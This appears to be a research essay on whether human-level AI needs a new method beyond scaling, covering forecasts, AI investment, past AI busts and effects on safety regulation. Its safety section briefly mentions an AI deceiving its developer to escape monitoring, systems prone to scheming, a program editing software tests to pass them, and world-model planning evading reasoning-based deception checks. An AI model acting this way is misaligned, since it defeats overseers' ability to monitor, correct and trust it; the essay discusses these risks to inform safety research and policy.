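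His best reply is that researchers don't have to identify every missing idea in advance. They can fix one weakness, find the next and try again as often as they like. AI also needs only the abilities that matter for research before it can help develop the others. A long list of missing ideas is therefore less discouraging, but the second point again assumes that current methods can produce a good enough researcher.

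Some of the evidence has changed since the debate. Demski had found that models made basic mistakes in mathematics as soon as his questions departed from the textbook. By late 2026, according to Rodriguez, AI had helped settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years. GPT-6 Astra's performance on unfamiliar puzzle games also makes it harder to argue that these systems can't handle anything new. They may still lack ideas they would need for years of work in a changing environment.

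Bouchard expects a longer delay and is much more certain that AGI won't arrive in the next few years. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, he says it is impossible to tell whether AGI is 30, 60, 90 or 120 years away, because nobody understands the missing science. But in a later note to *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, he puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2034 well below 1 in 5,000.

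So much uncertainty about when a discovery will come is hard to reconcile with Bouchard's confidence that it won't come in the next eight years. His list of six unsolved problems could explain how both are possible. By the extended Lindy formula, the chance of six advances within eight years is about 1 in 90 if each is as large as the transformer, 1 in 729 if each is as large as deep learning, and about 1 in 47,000 if each is as large as backpropagation. So his figure is roughly right if all six problems need separate advances larger than deep learning.

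Forethought thinks poor data efficiency and poor generalisation, which Bouchard counts as two problems, probably have a common cause. A method that solved both might also make it easier for models to keep learning after release. Bouchard's 2025 argument also relied on the claim that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field. That claim no longer looks true.

Bouchard rejects the idea that AI could invent its own successor, because people would first have to build an AI that can invent things. This argument would rule out the most extreme version of Alexander's and Forethought's hopes. But an AI assistant could still help human researchers test more ideas, which could shorten the search even if every idea came from a person.

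### What AI researchers think

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up language models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*.

This result supports the claim that AI needs new ideas, but it doesn't estimate the delay. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new method within three years. The result also concerns language models, not gradient descent. Live Science describes AGI as machines that learn at least as effectively as people.

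Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped organise the AAAI report, did connect the problem to data. He told Live Science that current methods train large circuits in which signals travel only forwards. He said these circuits have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, so they need huge amounts of data and still represent those concepts with gaps. Some respondents saw more promise in probabilistic programming, which represents knowledge as programs that can handle uncertainty. It has existed for years, so it may be one of the proposals that Alexander expects companies to try if scaling stalls.

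The survey is also old for this field. Live Science cites the fact that GPT-5 had not yet appeared as evidence of a slowdown, but OpenAI released it later that year. The researchers might answer differently after the results of 2026, although the improvement in models may not have come from scaling alone.

### If computing power grows more slowly

Wiblin considers 2028 to 2032 an important period because he doubts that companies can keep adding chips and electricity as quickly afterwards. By then, a single training run might cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion, and investors would be reluctant to pay that without clear evidence that AI could replace human labour on a large scale. He still expects AGI eventually, but says progress would depend more on building chip factories and making each chip more efficient.

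The earlier estimate of 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective computation includes a threefold gain from better training methods, which leaves about 3.6-fold from chips and spending. If the gain from chips and spending fell to 1.4-fold a year and training methods continued to improve as before, a thousandfold increase in effective computation would take about five years instead of three. It would take over nine years if the yearly gain from training methods also fell, to 1.5-fold, because researchers could run fewer large experiments.

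The effect on a search for new ideas could be larger. Alexander's calculation measures the wait in years, but some advances became possible only because computers improved. Suppose breakthroughs depend on growth in computing power rather than time. Computing power has grown 3.6-fold a year, or about 100,000-fold in the nine years since the transformer. Lindy's law then gives a 50% chance of another advance as large as the transformer by the time computing power has grown 100,000-fold again. That would take nine more years at the same rate, but 34 at 1.4-fold a year.

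This is probably too pessimistic, because researchers would still have the computers that companies had already built. They would also have more reason to look for new methods once scaling became too expensive, if someone kept funding the work. Slower growth would matter most if the missing method used less data but much more computation. It would hardly matter if the method were brain-like and needed little computation, as Byrnes expects.

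### What current forecasts assume

Most published forecasts give a date for AGI without saying how it would be built, so they combine the chance that current methods succeed with the delay if they fail. Forecasters also define AGI differently. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, criticises the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI report for predicting AGI in 2027 without defining it, which leaves no clear way to judge the prediction a year later.

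The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has some of the earliest dates. Its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. The group expects that at some point in 2027 a company will probably be better off with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

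Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and METR's report was the biggest reason for them. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, the figure the group now infers from METR's report. Lifland and colleagues get most of their dates by extending recent trends, which gives results from February 2027 to mid-2028. These methods assume that current training will keep producing the improvements that lead to a human-level researcher, so they don't cover the case where it stops.

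According to Wiblin, the predicted date for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. By July 2026, before METR published its findings, the date had moved earlier, to October 2032.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, gets much later dates. Lee reports that its expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%.

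| Forecast | Event | Date or chance | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that can replace the best human ones | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | The website's own definition |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than top professionals at most non-physical work | 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
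| Astral Codex Ten | An advance as large as the transformer | 50% by 2035 | Breakthroughs follow Lindy's law |
| *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* | AGI that learns as efficiently as people | Under 1 in 5,000 by the end of 2034 | Several research problems remain unsolved |

Recent experience favours the earlier forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Zvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate. But forecasters who underestimate how far current methods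 will go in 18 months could still be right that human-level AI needs a new method.

The length of the delay matters most to people who doubt current methods. Suppose someone thinks these methods have a 50% chance of reaching human-level AI by the end of 2032. If they fail, Lindy's law gives a 40% chance of an advance as large as the transformer in the same six years, or a 13% chance of one as large as backpropagation. Assuming that one advance would be enough and that companies could use it at once, the total chance of human-level AI by then is 70% if the advance needed is as large as the transformer and about 57% if it is as large as backpropagation. For someone who gives current methods only a 10% chance, the totals are 46% and 22%.

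## What would a false start do to investment, computing hardware and research?

Companies are spending on AI as though much better systems will arrive within a few years. If human-level AI needs a new method and takes another decade, most of the computers they are buying now will be obsolete before it arrives.

### The sums at stake

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to guidance compiled at the end of October in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of this is for AI, though Amazon's share also pays for warehouses. Bank of America thinks the total for the large cloud companies could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports.

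The two leading AI companies earn far less than that. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives its third-quarter results, which are unaudited according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from two unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* cites one for its third-quarter revenue, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites the other for its operating loss.

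| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| The same rate for a year | $68 billion | $40 billion |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Commitments, mostly for computing | $901 billion | About $750 billion |

OpenAI prefers to quote a run rate, an informal figure that projects recent sales over a whole year. In October, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put the run rate at $50 billion after earlier reports of nearly $70 billion. OpenAI's finance chief has since confirmed close to $50 billion for the end of September. The run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, almost 20% below the company's own target, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. The same article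 gives OpenAI's computing commitments, which run to the end of the decade. Anthropic's commitments come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

Neither company says how much of its spending depends on capabilities that its models don't yet have. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic would need over 13 years to cover $901 billion, even if it had no other costs. Some of the growth it needs could come from wider use of today's models, since its existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year ago. But more than half of Fortune 500 companies already pay it at least $100,000 a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and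 staggering costs* (2026). Further growth will increasingly have to come from these companies handing more of their work to Anthropic's models, which probably requires more reliable models.

### If AI levels off but still sells

In the weak form of a false start, the cloud companies would keep their customers and would still have to recover the cost of their data centres. To recover a cost C over n years with a yearly return r, a company must earn this much each year, after paying for power and staff:

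C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Alphabet puts about 65% of its technical spending into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The other 35% goes into data centres, which last 7 to 40 years. Suppose all four companies split $730 billion in the same proportions, the data centres last 20 years and investors want a 10% annual return.

| | Cost | Yearly earnings needed if servers last 6 years | If servers last 3 years |
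|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $475 billion | $109 billion | $191 billion |
| Data centres | $255 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Total | $730 billion | $139 billion | $221 billion |

This covers only the spending of 2026. Bank of America's figure for 2027 would add about $220 billion a year, even with six-year servers.

Current sales make the smaller total believable. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and Microsoft's Azure revenue rose 48% to $33.2 billion, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. At that rate, the two bring in about $256 billion a year, though this includes ordinary cloud services and payments from AI companies. In the weak form, the cloud companies could probably recover much of what they have spent so far, but they would have little reason to spend a trillion dollars a year on expansion.

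However, prices would probably fall, because once the best model stops improving, rivals catch up and customers can choose the cheapest. If prices fell by 80% and use tripled, revenue would fall by 40%, and the companies would still owe the same amount for their chips. OpenAI's recent trouble shows how quickly customers compare products. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI's sales stalled after GPT-6.2 disappointed users, while Google's new Neon model gained market share.

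The AI companies are in a weaker position than the cloud companies because they have promised to pay for more computing than their current sales can cover. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. If the remaining $830 billion is spread evenly over the following six years, it will owe $138 billion a year, twice its current annualized sales. OpenAI's commitment of $750 billion over four years would average $188 billion a year, nearly four times its annualized sales.

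Anthropic and OpenAI both have enough cash for the near future. Anthropic held about $132 billion at the end of September and has since raised roughly $105 billion more. OpenAI reports having over $130 billion, though Forlini cites a forecast that it will use up $45 billion this year. But if sales levelled off for several years, either company could fail or have to renegotiate its contracts, even though millions of people found its product useful.

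### If the money stops

In the strong form, investors would stop funding these losses and the trouble would spread through the supply chain. Many of the AI companies' suppliers are also their investors. Amazon and Google own 28.4% of Anthropic between them, and each expects it to buy over $100 billion of computing. If Anthropic couldn't pay, they would lose both a customer and the value of their Anthropic shares. Broadcom, which has about $161 billion of Anthropic's equipment leases, also bought shares in November.

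A small version of this happened on 4 December, when news of OpenAI's stalled revenue reached the markets. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, fell 12%, and South Korea's main index fell 5.2%, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* and Forlini. Nvidia fell 8%, but its chief executive had also faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before.

The four largest companies would probably survive. They had $62 billion left after investment over the past year, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Only Microsoft had cash left over in the third quarter. The others could make up much of the shortfall by building less, but companies that rely on borrowing to build data centres don't have that option.

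### Two earlier busts

In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that no part of it had produced the major impact its researchers had promised.

Lighthill's main technical complaint was the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers ten options at each step has 100,000 sequences to check after five steps and 10 billion after ten, so methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones. He approved of automating specific tasks and using computers to study the brain, but saw little value in the work meant to connect the two, such as general-purpose robots.

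British research shrank to a few universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Large-scale support returned only in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a £350 million computing project that the government set up partly in response to Japanese competition. American funding also fell in the 1970s, though Congress had begun pressing the Pentagon to favour military projects before Lighthill wrote his report.

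Several ideas from this period survived. Route planners still use descendants of A*, a search method from 1968. Prolog, a programming language based on logic, became central to Japan's AI plans in the 1980s. Geoffrey Hinton, a doctoral student in Edinburgh when the report came out, kept working on neural networks, though few people around him took them seriously. He later co-wrote the 1986 paper on backpropagation.

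The second bust followed a boom that began with a successful product, an expert system called XCON. Digital Equipment Corporation used it to choose the parts for customers' computer orders, and by the mid-1980s it was saving an estimated $40 million a year. Other companies hoped to turn their own experts' knowledge into rules. Many bought Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, promised computers that could reason and hold a conversation within ten years.

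The Lisp-machine market, worth roughly half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run the same programs for less. Expert systems lasted longer, but they failed on cases their rules didn't cover and grew harder to maintain as people added rules. The Pentagon's research agency cut its AI budget sharply in the late 1980s, and the Japanese project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals. Funding stayed weak into the 1990s, and for years afterwards many researchers avoided calling their work AI. Banks and insurers still use rule-based software, and automatic memory management, which Lisp introduced, is now standard in many programming languages.

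Backpropagation, the method that eventually replaced expert systems, was already a year old when the Lisp market collapsed, but neural networks didn't get large commercial funding until after 2012. The delay came mostly from a shortage of computing power and data rather than ideas.

### Would paying customers prevent another collapse?

In 1973, AI research depended mostly on government funding, so a critical report could do a lot of damage. Today it depends much more on customers, who would not all stop paying if AGI were late. Over 11,900 customers paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the past year, up from about 950 a year earlier, and about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT.

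Expert systems also had satisfied customers, but XCON's savings didn't help companies whose experts' work was harder to turn into rules. Today's models do a much wider range of work, which makes a complete collapse less likely. But Anthropic charges mainly for use, so customers can cut back quickly, and its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

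The financial commitments are larger this time, however. When the Lisp machines failed, their buyers mostly lost only what they had already paid. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend about $1.65 trillion, much of it on computers that nobody has built yet.

### What would remain

The buildings and power connections would last longest. Lindy's law gives a median wait of nine years for another advance as large as the transformer. After nine years, the $255 billion of data centres in the earlier example would still be worth $140 billion, assuming straight-line depreciation over 20 years. A new owner might have to replace the cooling and wiring, but would already have a large grid connection, which can take years to get.

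The $475 billion of servers would be fully depreciated after six years. If the computation that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a new chip costing an eighth as much can do the work of a six-year-old one. The old chip may also use so much electricity that it isn't worth running, even if it is free. The telecoms crash of 2001, by contrast, left behind optical fibre that companies could use for decades.

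Trained researchers would remain useful for longer, if someone kept paying them. It is harder to judge how much of the software would remain useful, because that depends on the new method. Engineers have spent years making programs that calculate gradients and multiply large tables of numbers quickly. A new kind of network that still learned by gradient descent could use nearly all of this software. A method with a different update rule might use only the multiplication programs, and one that relied on irregular searches might run badly on today's AI chips even with new software. In 2020, the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this problem the hardware lottery, because an idea can win by suiting the available computers rather than by being the best.

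### Could a new method scale up within months?

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten claims that a company could quickly give a new method enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. We can test this with Cotra's estimates. A cluster of 100,000 high-end chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

| Training requirement | Operations | Time on 100,000 chips |
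|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ | 7 hours |
| A thousand lifetimes | 10²⁷ | 290 days |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 2 × 10³² | 160,000 years |

The existing computers would be more than sufficient for a new method that learned as efficiently as a person and ran well on these chips, but far from sufficient for one that still needed trillions of samples to train a brain-sized network. Alexander's claim therefore depends on the new method needing far less data or far less computation per sample.

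The chips may also be in use. Anthropic usually books its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, and it recently had to buy $5 billion of extra capacity at short notice and higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. In the weak form of a false start, a company might have to take chips away from paying customers to test something new. In the strong form, chips would be cheap but few companies would have money for experiments.

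Researchers would also have to learn how the method behaved at larger scales. Four rounds of increasingly large tests would take a year if each round lasted three months. So Alexander is right that the wait should be much shorter than the 26 years between the backpropagation paper and the success of deep learning. But "months" seems optimistic unless the method is both efficient and easy to run on current chips.

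### Who is paying for the search?

Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thinks it is now returning to an age of research, but with much bigger computers. He doubts that making current systems 100 times larger would transform what they can do. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

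Investors have given Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, about $3 billion, and valued it at $32 billion in April 2025 although it had no product. Sutskever argues that the money goes further than it seems to, because larger companies use much of their computing to serve customers rather than for research. The company keeps its methods secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it has made progress.

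AMI Labs, which LeCun co-founded after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion in early 2026 to develop world models. LeCun's designs predict an abstract description of what happens next, leaving out details such as the exact movement of every leaf. His team at Meta had tested this approach with V-JEPA 2, which learned from over a million hours (114 years) of video and then from only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could direct a robot arm to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in a new laboratory, succeeding in 65% to 80% of attempts. V-JEPA 2 needed very little robot data, but it used a great deal of video and still learned by gradient descent.

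Flapping Airplanes comes closest to working on the data gap itself. It started in January 2026 with $180 million from investors including Google Ventures and Sequoia, and it aims to train capable models on far less data than today's models need. Its founders treat the brain as proof that this is possible but don't plan to copy it closely. Investors backed the idea before the company had published any result showing it could do this.

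These three companies have raised about $4.2 billion in all. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spend that much on buildings and equipment in about two days. This comparison understates spending on new methods, since large companies also fund such research, including Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4. Early research can also be cheap. The largest model in the original transformer paper trained on eight chips in three and a half days.

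Testing an idea at full scale costs far more, and Alexander is probably right that the success of current methods makes such tests harder. Sutskever similarly complains that scaling drew so much attention that there are now more companies than ideas. A start-up also has to compete for chips and staff with companies that already have products to sell. Safe Superintelligence, for example, lost one of its co-founders, Daniel Gross, to Meta in 2025.

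But the boom also funds work on rival methods. It is hard to imagine investors valuing a company without a product at $32 billion if ChatGPT had failed. In the weak form of a false start, companies would still have revenue and a new reason to spend some of it on other methods. A crash would make chips cheaper to buy and researchers cheaper to hire, but it would probably deter the investors that companies like Flapping Airplanes need before they have anything to sell.

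## What would a false start mean for AI safety and regulation?

If human-level AI needs a method that nobody has found yet, researchers and governments have more time to prepare for it, but they may spend that time preparing for the wrong kind of system.

### More years to prepare

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, a reply to a prediction of AGI by 2027, Kannegieter (2024) is hopeful about a longer wait. He argues that it would bring another decade of progress on technical safety and on trust between governments. He also thinks predicting that AGI is near does harm, because leaders who expect a race to end within three years can justify almost anything that might win it, from nationalising AI companies to shutting out foreign researchers. Some of his technical evidence is out of date, including a best score of 43% on the ARC puzzles, but his argument about the extra time doesn't depend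 on it.

A false start would also give regulators practice. An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 requires the largest AI developers to undergo yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Auditors have little experience of this work, and a decade would give them about ten rounds to learn which questions to ask to find problems.

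The extra years from a false start would be less useful if funding disappeared. Many safety researchers work for AI companies, so a crash would end some of their projects too. And a decade of studying language models may not help much with whatever replaces them.

### A new method with little warning

Byrnes also expects language models to fall short, but the prospect frightens him. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that their replacement is probably 5 to 25 years away and expects it to arrive almost without warning. He thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, it would need at most about 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that reasons much better and faster than people in nearly every field. That might take two years or a single training run. In the AI 2027 scenario, the same step takes millions of person-years.

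Developers might still be testing the system when this happened, before anyone had sold or used an earlier version. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system.

The scenario requires training to take very little computation. Besides his guess of one gaming card, Byrnes says the new method would need a thousandth of the computation that developers used in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². A gaming card that managed 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take over six years to do this. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips for a couple of weeks. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, those chips would perform about 5 × 10²¹ operations. His figures are only roughly consistent, but they all describe hardware that a small company could rent without attracting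 attention.

Other estimates of the computation in a human lifetime are 15 to 50 times higher than 2 × 10²². A reader who replied to Byrnes gives 3 × 10²³, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025, and Cotra gives 10²⁴, which would have cost under $1 million at the same price. So even if Byrnes's estimate is 50 times too low, training would still be cheap. Memory is a bigger problem for the single card. A card with 32 gigabytes could hold about 1/3,000 of a network that used one byte per synapse.

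The scenario also depends on AI going quickly from below human level to above it. Byrnes argues that language models became useful early because they copy human writing, which also limits how far they can go. A brain-like learner would have to work everything out for itself, so most of the research would come before it could do anything that language models can't. After that, he expects it to surpass people through more training, with little further research, as AlphaZero did.

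Go is a reasonable test of this. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to better than the best in 25 hours. But the same reader points out that earlier Go programs spent years within the human range. He estimates that going from skilled to clearly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. If that applied to Byrnes's two-week run, ten chips would need between 14 months and nearly 12 years, while 1,000 chips would need between 4 and 42 days. So a company with a data centre could move as fast as Byrnes expects, but a team in a basement probably couldn't.

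The reader's main objection is that a weaker version would come first. A version that needed 1,000 lifetimes of computation could be useful, and only a company with a very large cluster could train it. Developers would probably also combine it with language models, which would make progress smoother. Byrnes replies that language models can already do whatever a weak version could, so it would attract little attention. He also thinks copying would hold back a brain-like learner. A person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, whereas a language model learns to repeat it.

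Another reader argues that evolution built the brain from improvements that were each useful on their own. If there were 20, researchers who had found ten might have a mediocre or extremely expensive AGI. A third replies that a modern steam engine copied piece by piece may not work at all until the last piece is in place.

The history of neural networks partly supports both sides. Banks used them to read cheques in the 1990s while most AI researchers ignored them, so a weak version of an important method can go unnoticed. But ten years then passed between the image-recognition success of 2012 and ChatGPT. Byrnes thinks the next method would advance faster because it wouldn't need huge data centres or a large new pool of experts. This is plausible if training takes as little computation as he believes.

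An older essay with a similar premise, *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, allows much more time. It predicts that researchers will run the brain's algorithm at scale within ten years of its publication, and that a start-up could afford to surpass the smartest person within another ten. One reader gave a 75% chance that the algorithm would fit into a handful of papers, but well under 5% that researchers would run it at scale within the first ten years.

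### Would control over large clusters still matter?

If advanced AI needs a lot of computation, governments can monitor or restrict the few places that have enough chips. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that this will probably remain possible, because most ways of learning from less data use more computation. It estimates that training human-level AI would take at least a thousand times the computation that the best gaming card can provide. Its estimate for running a trained system is less certain. One card might be enough, but the paper argues that the system probably could not improve itself much on that card.

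Existing results mostly support this. Kim and colleagues, for example, cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75, but used about 11,000 times as much computation. However, in a comment on the post, Byrnes says data efficiency isn't the main reason he expects training to take little computation. He relies mainly on his estimate of how much calculation the brain does, and evidence about how much computation today's data-saving methods use doesn't bear directly on that estimate.

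A thousand gaming cards is also a fairly small cluster. In a year, it would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, as many as 250 high-end chips could. At the 2025 price, that costs about $2 million. Controlling large clusters would therefore work only if the real requirement were far above the post's minimum.

The strongest evidence for Byrnes would be a theory of the cortex that worked when programmed. A small system that learned a useful skill from scratch, with less data and computation than a language model needs, would also support him. The reply would gain support if start-ups such as Flapping Airplanes managed to use less data but needed bigger training runs to do it, or if an early version of a new method appeared at a large company as an addition to a language model.

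If no such method appears, we can't conclude much, because Byrnes expects it to look unimportant until shortly before the end. His premise about current systems is easier to test. A language model that founded a company and grew it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help would undermine the scenario.

### Rules based on training computation

Several laws use training computation to decide which AI models need special rules. Developers can estimate this computation before training starts, whereas dangerous abilities are harder to measure. Under the EU AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. California, New York and Illinois use 10²⁶ and place their strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million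 in yearly revenue.

| System | Training operations | Compared with the EU threshold | Compared with the US state thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| One human lifetime, Cotra's estimate | 10²⁴ | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 gaming cards for a year | 3 × 10²⁴ | 30% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 times | 20% |
| 1,000 human lifetimes | 10²⁷ | 100 times | 10 times |

Suppose a start-up trains a system from scratch with 10²⁴ operations. The system learns office jobs as quickly as a new employee, and the start-up sells it in Europe and the United States.

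In Europe, the system falls below the Act's threshold, but a model also qualifies if tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria for designation, starting with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and the amount of computation. The start-up's system might look unremarkable on all of these, but it would stand out on later criteria, which include how well a model adapts to new tasks and how autonomous it is. The Commission must also change the thresholds when better algorithms make that necessary.

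These powers work only if officials notice the system in time. Under the Commission's guidelines, smaller versions of a general-purpose model stay within the rules if the larger original met the test (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), but this system has no larger original. The Act also generally exempts models that a developer is still researching and hasn't put on the market. In Byrnes's scenario, the system becomes superhuman at that stage.

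The American laws would barely cover the start-up's system. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) only encourages developers to report serious incidents with models below the threshold. If a covered model dangerously deceived its developer to escape monitoring, the developer would have to report it within 15 days in California, and within 72 hours under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The start-up wouldn't have to report the same behaviour under either law. New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state, where a new learning method could easily begin.

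The result changes if the start-up adds its method to an existing language model, because California and New York count the original training as well as later modifications. A system built on a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train could qualify no matter how little computation the start-up added. If early versions are hybrids, as Byrnes's critic expects, the current laws may cover some of them.

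California's legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. A state department must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. New York's first recommendations are due in 2028. A legislature might need most of Byrnes's two years to act on either state's recommendations.

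Lowering the thresholds would be a poor solution. At the 2025 price, 2 × 10²² operations cost about $13,000, so a threshold that low would cover thousands of harmless projects. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that even a threshold of 10²⁶ will cover about 30 models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today. A second trigger based on what a system can do, or how quickly it learns, would be more useful. Ordinary laws on fraud, hacking and unsafe products would still apply to the start-up, but mostly after someone had been harmed.

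### Which safety research would carry over?

Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance assume language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. He expects AI built with the next method to be more prone to scheming and deception, so he thinks studying current models teaches us little about it. If the missing pieces are much like today's algorithms, as *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts, more of today's safety research would still apply.

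Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent. Their general approach doesn't depend on the network having learned from human text. McGrath and colleagues (2022) found familiar chess concepts inside AlphaZero, which was trained without human games. Detailed findings about transformers would be less useful for understanding a brain-like learner. Such a system would also keep changing its weights, so researchers would have to keep checking whether their earlier findings still held.

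Developers can also look for signs of deception in the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. This research is the most likely to become obsolete, because a system that plans by imagining outcomes in a world model doesn't need to put its plans into words. Some imagined plans would still be easy to inspect, such as those that Dreamer 4's simulator produces as video, but the abstract predictions in LeCun's designs would be much harder to check. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that a system might be safer if its developers trained the world model only to predict and didn't let rewards change it.

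Evaluations have a different weakness, which Byrnes points out: a system that keeps learning may fail a test today and later work out how to do the same task. Developers could instead measure how quickly the system learns a harmless task of similar difficulty, much as ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player needs. Isolated test environments and outside testers would still be useful, but testing would have to be more frequent. California's law normally requires large developers to summarise the risks from internal use every three months, which is enough time for six of Byrnes's two-week training runs.

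Research on reward design seems most likely to carry over, since any system that learns from rewards can exploit a badly chosen one. A developer who rewards a program for passing software tests may get one that edits the tests. Both Byrnes and his critic recommend more work on this. Experiments with language models may understate the danger, because those models learn a great deal about human behaviour from text before any reward changes them, while Byrnes's learner wouldn't start by copying people.

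A false start would also leave safety researchers with capable AI assistants. Byrnes welcomes their help but expects language models to remain ordinary productivity tools. Language models may already be more than that, since METR found that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Byrnes is more pessimistic about help from the new systems, because he thinks inventing superintelligence would be much easier than safety research for any system good enough to do both.

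### Would people still believe the warnings?

Some forecasters have said that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. If AI progress levels off instead, many people will remember the date but not the conditions attached to it.

A missed date should reduce trust in the forecaster, but not eliminate it. Suppose we think two forecasters are equally likely to be right. One gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and the other gives 5%, so they give 50% and 95% chances that it won't arrive by then. If it doesn't, our confidence in the first forecaster should fall from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%. The first forecaster's arguments about how dangerous AGI would be should lose even less credibility, because they don't depend on the date.

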